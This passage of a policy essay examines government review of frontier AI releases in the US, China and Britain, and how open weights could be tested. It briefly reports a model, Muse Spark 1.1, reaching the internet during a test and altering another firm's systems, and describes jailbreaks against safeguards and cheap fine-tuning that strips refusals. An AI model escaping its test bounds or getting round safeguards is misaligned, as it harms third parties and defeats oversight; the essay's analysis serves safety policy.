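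| Shutdown of two Anthropic models, 12 June | None published | None; controls lasted 18 days | Commerce Department | None visible; private talks |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None published | None; lasted 12 days | White House offices | None visible |
| Framework, finished by 1 August | "State-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, not clearly defined | Up to 30 days | Officials from several offices | None visible |

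President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would then set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to such models and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to use them before everyone else.

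The government's 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, so the public could wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The threshold determines which models the government wants to see, but not which are safe to release. A developer whose model crosses it can't learn from the order what would count as passing. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave good advice on biological weapons would fall outside the scheme.

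On paper, the order is weaker than drug, broker-advertising or nuclear approval. It cannot be used to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, and it gives nobody a right to sue. It also built on existing practice. In May the Commerce Department had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

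### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

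Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and the government acted within about a day. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it, under export-control law, to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing for the government's records. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

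The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of the trick, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7.

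If Anthropic is right, the government took away a widely used product to suppress an ability that people could already download, which would be a clear false refusal. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the finding, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is right.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the trick more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude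 Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The President had signed an order disclaiming any such approval four weeks earlier.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. One of its customers, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June, but the government dropped the controls a week later. The order worked quickly because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of the models. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have arrived three days after people could download them.

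### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. That day, it announced that it had already shown officials what the models could do and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The White House's cyber and science offices had raised concerns, and the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The delay was meant to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the models.

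Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. It probably was voluntary legally, but Anthropic's two best models were still offline when OpenAI agreed, and no sensible company would have ignored that. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the think tank Center for American Progress cites in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

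The twelve-day delay was short, slightly less than the time a new brokerage must wait before publishing an advertisement. OpenAI also kept some paying customers throughout, so the limited release was much less disruptive than a shutdown. Nobody outside the process knows what the officials tested, whether they found anything, or what changed between 26 June and 8 July.

### The unpublished framework

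Officials met their deadline for the voluntary framework and previewed it on 4 August to staff from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed records of who does. Officials from across the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

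Officials also asked companies to submit models close to their final form. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why that is sensible. The review's vague coverage is a bigger problem. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that a developer and the White House could disagree about whether a model is "state of the art" and therefore belongs in the review.

The White House decided to give details of the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order had made the hacking tests secret but not the framework. When reporters asked about this, a White House official said the government did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

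Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). The government now argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

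Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a model before its release. So officials were still clearing partners long after GPT-5.6 came out, though the list doesn't include the partners' identities or which models they received.

### Critics and the administration's reply

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute both think the United States now has a de facto licensing system. They argue that a company can't freely refuse a request from officials who have just forced a competitor to shut down its products.

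The Center for American Progress also fears political favouritism. Officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while letting through a competitor's in which the President's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic's case gives some reason for suspicion. Rasser notes that in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how its models would be used, and a senior Pentagon official called Amodei a liar.

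But officials also delayed OpenAI's model, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. When a standard is unpublished, nobody can tell an honest decision from a vindictive one. The FDA at least tells a company why it rejected a drug. Cato opposes an FDA-style regime for AI but considers the White House's approach worse in some ways, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds under powers that Congress has defined.

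Secrecy may also help large companies. The left-right coalition that asked the White House in September to publish the framework, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made this complaint among others. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies that have read the framework can plan launches around it, which gives them an advantage over start-ups that haven't. The advantage is probably small for now because most start-ups' models are too weak to come under review, but it will grow as those models approach the threshold.

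Foreign governments had a different complaint in June, because some allies had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems and lost access overnight. A French presidential candidate, Bruno Retailleau, warned that a country that relies on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

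The administration presents its policy as a way to defend computer systems without burdening the industry. The White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises protecting government networks and critical infrastructure. There is a reasonable case for early access, because a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to install fixes. In July the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where agencies and AI companies coordinate that work. On the withheld messages, the administration argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

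Keeping the test questions secret is also reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding how long a review can take, who makes the decision or what a developer can do about a bad result. The NRC, for example, keeps plants' security details secret but publishes its safety rules. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proper resources, protection against capture and clear emergency powers. He argues that the present arrangement is open to capture because one company's untested claim about a competitor led to a worldwide shutdown.

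### The exemption for open weights

The August framework leaves out open-weight models, the only kind the government could not switch off after release. Three people familiar with the policy described the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption is for models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Chinese open-weight models seem to escape review too, since the framework reportedly covers only closed American models. According to Axios, the framework's own terms do not restrict open models after their release.

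Officials seemed unsure about the exemption from the start. On the day of the previews, they told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). Nine days later, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include these models once they reached frontier level, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

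By early December the White House had not publicly confirmed the change. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. The list of withheld records includes only one version of the framework, dated 31 July, before the reports of a change. A newer version could exist but not be listed, because Protect Democracy had asked for the text that officials finished by 1 August. American open-weight models are most likely still exempt, and officials probably mean to review the strongest ones when they catch up.

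Whether open models catch up depends on how the threshold is defined. It could be a fixed level of hacking ability, roughly that of Mythos 5. If the best open models stay 4 to 7 months behind at hacking, as the UK institute found GLM-5.2 to be, one would match Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. But if the threshold rises with each new closed model, an open model that stays a few months behind will never reach it, even when it is far more dangerous than anything available today.

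Supporters of the exemption stress the value of open-weight models to small businesses. Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models, and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned for open models over the summer, when some officials wanted to restrict Chinese ones. The open models were also weaker than the best closed ones, so a review for state-of-the-art hacking ability would have found less in them. Delaying American developers would not slow Chinese ones. Some people also think testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when a user can remove them in minutes.

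Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues the opposite in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he doesn't think publishing weights should excuse a developer from reducing the risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because the testing company made a mistake, and it altered another firm's systems. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after releasing the model. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would put it outside the framework however capable it was.

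MacCarthy responds to the point about safeguards by noting that people can strip them from closed models too, by fine-tuning a model or training another one on its answers. That is true, but only a closed model's developer can do anything about it. A better response is that reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves before testing it. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. Reviewers deciding whether weights can be released mainly need to know whether the answer would have worked.

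The argument from competition is a better reason to make review fast and free for small developers than to have no review. China is a harder problem, because Moonshot has no reason to volunteer for an American review. MacCarthy would make passing a review a condition of entering the US market and would seek an agreement with China on the worst risks. Both measures would take much longer than changing a seven-page framework.

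Early access for defenders would be especially useful with open weights, because attackers can keep a copy of the model and no developer can block their requests. The exemption therefore does little harm while open models are well behind, but it could do a great deal when the first of them catches up.

### China's test for public chatbots

China has reviewed far more AI products than any other country. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company can't launch the service until the authorities accept the filing, so the process is closer to approval than to filing.

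The company first runs its own tests. A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, lists 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones. Staff check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96 percent of those must pass. A national standard with broadly similar tests took effect in November 2025.

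The limit on refusing harmless questions is a good idea, because it stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 would have been easier to judge against such a limit. But the Chinese tests mainly cover speech. TC260-003 advises developers to watch for deception, self-replication, and help with malware or biological weapons, without setting a pass mark for any of them.

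Officials then test the model themselves, first in the company's province and then in Beijing. The whole process has no published deadline, and Chinese lawyers commonly tell clients to expect three to six months. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on its second attempt, after a process that took months.

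The authorities had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Hundreds of other products, built on models that had already passed, went through a simpler local registration. The government names the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders can't calculate how often it refuses them.

The rules apply to public services in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there, and they include no separate procedure for publishing weights. A Chinese developer therefore seems to need no approval to post a model on a foreign website. But anyone who downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot for Chinese users must file or register the chatbot. Under TC260-003, a service built on another company's model should use one that has already passed review, which gives open-weight developers a commercial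 reason to file.

The Chinese tests also show that reviewing a service may reveal little about the weights. DeepSeek's R1 avoided many questions about Chinese politics. The American company Perplexity fine-tuned it to answer them and published its own version in February 2025, a month after R1 came out. DeepSeek's chatbot inside China still had to follow the rules, but anyone elsewhere could download a model without the restrictions. Similar methods could remove a model's refusal to help with hacking.

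### Britain's tests without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute has tested unreleased models since shortly after the government set it up in November 2023. Leading developers agreed to government testing at a summit at Bletchley Park that month. No law requires developers to take part or sets a time limit for the review. The institute does not certify models as safe and cannot block their release. Developers decide when to give it access and when to launch.

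In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also attacked Sonnet's safeguards and found that known jailbreaks usually got past the ones they tested. They published the Sonnet results in November 2024, about a month after Anthropic released the model. Sonnet was not capable enough for its weak safeguards to cause a disaster, but a reviewer with a veto would have had to decide before the launch whether they were acceptable.

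Government testing can still improve a product when the testers have no power to block its release. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, the British testers found seven general ways to get past its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI worked on fixes. American testers found security holes that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI closed them within one business day of the report. Developers have good reasons to cooperate in such cases, since they want to fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

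Companies cooperate less reliably when a launch is close. Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, according to TIME magazine, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise. Testing a hosted model after release is still useful. The institute also tests open-weight models, but nothing public suggests that it had access to GLM-5.2 before the weights were released.

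## What would weights have to pass, and how sure must the reviewer be?

Because users can alter published weights, the reviewer has to estimate what a determined user could turn the model into, rather than test it only as shipped. A model may refuse every request for help with a weapon and still contain the knowledge needed to help. The reviewer then has to decide how much doubt to accept about a release that nobody can undo.

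In 1937 the laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, passed a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Counting a model's refusals before publishing its weights would also be testing the wrong thing.

### Testing what users could make

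Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. They also point out that a single skilled team can deliberately remove the model's refusals and post its version online for people with no technical skill to download. The reviewer should therefore ask what a well-equipped attacker could do with the weights, even if hardly any users fit that description.

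Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as good at biology or hacking as the researchers could make them.

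They compared these versions with o3, one of OpenAI's best hosted models at the time. Where they could, they also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the Chinese models, though often narrowly. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and beat R1 by roughly 3 to 5 points. It never beat o3 at hacking, and none of the models could complete an attack on the study's simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that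 even the altered model fell short of High, and the company published the weights.

Testing only the shipped version of a model can be misleading. On one test that required long written answers about creating biological threats, the shipped gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts.

The researchers had limited training material and basic tools, so they may have underestimated what a real attacker could do. They also did not alter the Chinese models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison may have made gpt-oss look worse than it was. An outside reviewer would need to repeat such a study, because the company that ran this one also wanted to publish the model.

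Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The American company Thinking Machines has since done one for its Inkling models. It brought in four outside organisations to look for dangers and made versions of the models that complied with harmful requests. The company's July 2026 post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, reports that these versions gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, compared with open models that people could already download, but it gives no scores. The test also seems weaker than OpenAI's, because OpenAI trained its model to get better at dangerous tasks as well as to stop refusing.

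There is still no standard procedure for testing whether safeguards survive changes to a model. Users can alter a model in many ways besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or compressing it. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard can survive one kind of alteration and fail against another, and that testing every combination is impractical. Developers of new safeguards often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders attack the same safeguards, the best hold up for only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only tens of dollars and a few minutes to defeat even a safeguard that survived thousands of steps.

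A more promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge to suppress. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable methods available. But it doesn't always work. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. A user can also give a model the material that was left out. And according to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), showing that the information is gone doesn't prove that an attacker will need long to restore the ability, because two models can contain equally little about a subject while one learns it much faster. A reviewer should give credit for filtered data only after skilled outsiders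 have tried to restore the ability and failed.

### Harm beyond what is already available

Marginal risk is the harm that a release would add to what people can already do with other models, search engines and books. If thousands of people already have an equally capable model on their computers, blocking another one does little to protect anyone. In 2024 NTIA advised the government to consider restricting weights only where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It found too little evidence at the time to justify any restriction, and it wanted officials to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and prepare a response in advance.

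Marginal risk depends heavily on what the new weights are compared with. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. This comparison makes publication look safer than it is, because the owner of a hosted model can still intervene. The better comparison is with weights that people can already download, altered as thoroughly as the new ones.

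That baseline keeps rising. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, though well behind the leading American models. It helped with attacks without refusing. A developer who wants to publish a model with the same skills can now argue that its marginal risk is close to zero.

The comparison should cover price and ease of use as well as skill, because a cheaper or easier model can give more people an ability that older models already had. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 a run instead of about $85. DeepSeek's V4-Pro didn't get as far but cost only $1.19. An attacker with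 many targets might prefer the cheapest model, and a reviewer who compared only the best scores would miss that.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose a reviewer allows any model whose dangerous abilities are at most 5 percent greater than those of the best model already published. Each release can raise the baseline for the next, so the permitted level could double after 15 releases. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. The reviewer could set a fixed ceiling, such as meaningful help for a novice making a known biological weapon, and refuse any model above it, even one only slightly more capable than the last.

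A fixed ceiling works only while every capable developer stays below it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general ability. General ability is a poor measure of weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been much safer. But if a developer outside the reviewer's reach publishes a model above the ceiling, refusing similar models will achieve little, and defence becomes more useful.

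Better defences can also change whether weights pass. Tse and colleagues would judge a model partly by how well society could cope with it, for instance whether firms that make DNA to order check their customers' orders. Weights that are too dangerous one year may therefore be acceptable the next, and a reviewer who refuses a release should explain what would have to change.

### How much doubt is too much?

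A simplified example shows why the reviewer has to be surer about weights than about a product that can be recalled. Suppose a safe release brings 1 unit of benefit, and a dangerous one would do 100 units of harm if nobody stopped it. Call the chance that the model is dangerous *p*, and the share of the harm done before a recall *f*. Release does more good than harm on average if

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 100*f*

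which is the same as

*p* < 1 / (1 + 100*f*)

If a recall prevents 90 percent of the harm, *f* is 0.1, and release is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below 9.1 percent. Published weights cannot be recalled, so *f* is 1 and the limit falls to 0.99 percent.

Suppose 5 percent of the models developers submit are dangerous. The reviewer's test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test misses 10 of them. It also passes 855 of the 950 safe models. So 10 of the 865 models that pass, or 1.16 percent, are dangerous. If the test caught 90 percent of the dangerous models instead, it would miss only 5, and 0.58 percent of the models that passed would be dangerous.

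| | No test | Test catches 80% | Test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models let through, out of 50 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Safe models let through, out of 950 | 950 | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model let through is dangerous | 5% | 1.16% | 0.58% |
| Recallable product (limit 9.1%) | Release | Release | Release |
| Published weights (limit 0.99%) | Hold back | Hold back | Release |

The same test result can therefore justify releasing a hosted model but not its weights. If developers published the weights of all 865 models that passed the weaker test, the harm would exceed the benefit by 145 units. With the better test, the benefit would exceed the harm by 355 units.

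The recallable product meets its limit without any test, but testing would still increase the net benefit. Releasing all 1,000 models would bring 450 units, while releasing only those that passed the weaker test would bring 755. Either test would also block 95 safe models, whose developers had done nothing wrong.

### Where would the numbers come from?

Nobody knows what share of submitted models would be dangerous. If the share were 10 percent instead of 5, a model that passed even the better test would still have a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too high for releasing weights.

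The harm is even harder to estimate. If a dangerous model did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the limit for weights would fall to 0.1 percent, and the test would have to catch more than 98 percent of dangerous models. A single figure would also not distinguish a model that helps with fraud from one that helps start a pandemic, so the reviewer would need a separate limit for each kind of harm.

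The test's accuracy may be the biggest problem. In the original example, a test has to catch about 83 percent of dangerous models before the weights clear the limit. To measure its accuracy, reviewers would need models they already knew were dangerous. If the test caught 18 of 20 such models, its true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. Reviewers probably don't have 20, and those they do have may differ from the next model they review. Adding a second test helps less than it seems if both tests miss the same models, as with nuclear safeguards that fail together.

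The gap between hosted access and published weights may be smaller than the example suggests. Published weights sometimes do less than their full harm, because victims can repair their systems and attackers move on to newer models. Recalling a hosted model sometimes prevents less than nine-tenths of the harm. If the model helps one person make a dangerous virus, switching it off the next day may achieve nothing. The main protection in that case is monitoring that stops the request.

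The chance of danger a reviewer can accept depends heavily on marginal risk. If equally dangerous weights were already online, a new release might add only 5 units of harm, and the reviewer could accept a chance of almost 17 percent. But hosted access could preserve much of the benefit after a refusal. Suppose hosting provides 0.8 of the 1 unit of benefit and limits the harm of a dangerous model to 10 units. Publishing the weights would then add only 0.2 units of benefit and risk another 90 units of harm, so the limit would be about 0.2 percent, which neither test in the example is good enough to meet.

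In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did a similar calculation for drugs, using real data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones to work out how strict trials should be. By convention, a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. They found that a limit of 24 to 28 percent would be better for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent would be better for prostate cancer.

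Their threshold corresponds to the share of dangerous models that a test misses, 20 or 10 percent in the example above. It doesn't give the chance that an approved product is bad, which also depends on how many bad products companies submit. Their argument for varying the standard does apply to AI. A reviewer could accept more doubt about whether a model helps with spam than about whether it helps with viruses, and more doubt about hosting a model than about publishing its weights. But AI has nothing like the disease figures, so an exact percentage would mostly reflect someone's judgement. Publishing the number can still be useful, because outsiders can then argue with it.

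In a 2022 model, Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani compare approval before a product's launch, withdrawal after launch, and liability, which makes the firm pay for harm. The firm runs costly tests before launch, and everyone keeps learning about the product afterwards. If enough bad news arrives, the firm or the regulator can withdraw it. This makes it reasonable to launch on weaker evidence, because a mistake needn't last.

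Published weights don't offer that chance, so more of the learning has to happen before release. Liability is an imperfect substitute. Henry and colleagues would shield firms from liability when their products greatly benefit other people, as prescription drugs do, because fear of lawsuits could keep such products off the market. A developer that gives its model away is in a similar position, since users get most of the value. But the victims of a serious attack may never have used the model, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

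### What counts as a new model?

A review would be of little use if the developer could change the model substantially the next day, but requiring a full review for every small fix would be unworkable. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices, which companies update much more often than drugs.

Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission get it after the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make it less safe or effective or raise a new kind of safety question. Makers usually don't have to run clinical trials. An AI developer could likewise argue that version 2.1 of a model is equivalent to version 2.0, and reviewers could then focus on the differences.

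The weakness is that a device can be cleared as equivalent to one that was itself cleared only as equivalent to another. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, got a metal hip joint cleared this way, and researchers later traced the chain of comparisons back through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the joint in 2010, when about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. Each comparison may have looked reasonable, but nobody had tested the final design in a clinical trial before it went on sale.

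A maker can even compare its device with one that has a history of recalls. In a 2023 *JAMA* paper, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues studied devices subject to the FDA's most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify the earlier device used for comparison in 127 cases, and in 56 of these (44 percent) that device had also had a recall of the same class. Devices cleared by comparison with such a device had about six times the risk of a serious recall. The study can't show that the old faults caused the new ones, but it is a strong reason not to treat earlier clearance as proof of safety.

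Developers should compare each new version of a model's weights with the last version that had a full review, so that small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. If someone later finds a serious danger in the reviewed version, developers should no longer be able to use it for comparison. Even a small change might need some testing, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

The FDA also lets makers of AI devices seek approval for future changes in advance. Congress gave it clear authority to do this in 2022. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and the risks they might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry it out without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans could retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as its accuracy stays above an agreed level.

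This would suit an AI developer that wanted to add a language or correct a known fault, but it would suit a major upgrade less well because developers often can't predict what a new training method will do. Tse and colleagues suggest retesting the affected parts after any significant change in the training data, training method, model design, tool use or release method. Under that rule, a model that had passed for hosted access would need more testing before its weights were published, even if they hadn't changed.

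None of these arrangements covers a stranger who alters the weights at home. European rules can make someone who modifies a model responsible for it as its provider, and the European Commission's guidelines suggest this applies when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than that, so the threshold would miss it, though it may be sensible for catching companies that substantially rebuild a model.

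The original review would have to allow for changes made to the weights after release. Reviewers could assume an attacker might spend a certain amount, perhaps $5 million on computing, and approve the weights only if changes costing up to that much didn't make them too dangerous. Ordinary fine-tunes would then need no separate approval, but a developer that spent more than that on its own new version would need another review. Reviewers would have to update the limit regularly as computing got cheaper and methods improved, and leave some margin for improvements that came after release.

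### Permission to train and permission to publish

Some decisions that affect the safety of weights are made long before there is a finished model to test. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes two gates, loosely based on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. A developer that planned to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training began. It would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow, and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place.

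Training would then proceed under supervision. Meanwhile, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet before deployment, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating how the developer could use it and which safety measures had to continue. The card could allow hosted access but forbid publishing the weights, so publication would in effect require a further approval.

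The training gate is more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A hosted developer can add filters to its service at any time, but a developer has to remove dangerous material from the training data before training. Early talks would also let the developer learn what the regulator expected before spending most of its money. The owners of the Shoreham nuclear plant did not find out until they had spent most of theirs.

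But a regulator would have to rely on forecasts because the model wouldn't exist yet, so it might block a harmless project or approve one that turned out to be dangerous. *Certified Safe* also concedes that a computing threshold may be a poor way to find risky models. Measures of size go out of date quickly. NTIA notes that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests. A low threshold would catch many harmless projects, but a high one would miss small, capable models, and the deployment gate would have to catch any dangerous models that the training gate missed.

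Tiered release divides the deployment decision into smaller steps. Thinking Machines would start with a limited group of hosted users, open the service to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Along the way, it would let some users fine-tune the model on its servers. The company would learn more from this than from ordinary hosted access because it could watch what people tried to change. It could also still stop them. But someone planning a serious attack would have good reason to wait for the weights.

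Özcan and colleagues suggest that approved researchers could download models too risky for everyone else. They point to UK Biobank, which gives approved scientists access to health data under security rules. For researchers who don't need the weights, they suggest controlled environments for working with a model without downloading it. These environments seem safer than downloads after the leak of Meta's LLaMA. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open release.

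The framework by Tse and colleagues turns the tiers into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, and the developer can publish. In the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict or stage access. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to weights, because it relies mostly on controls that stop working once the weights are published. A yellow model should therefore stay hosted until better defences or new evidence move it into the green zone.

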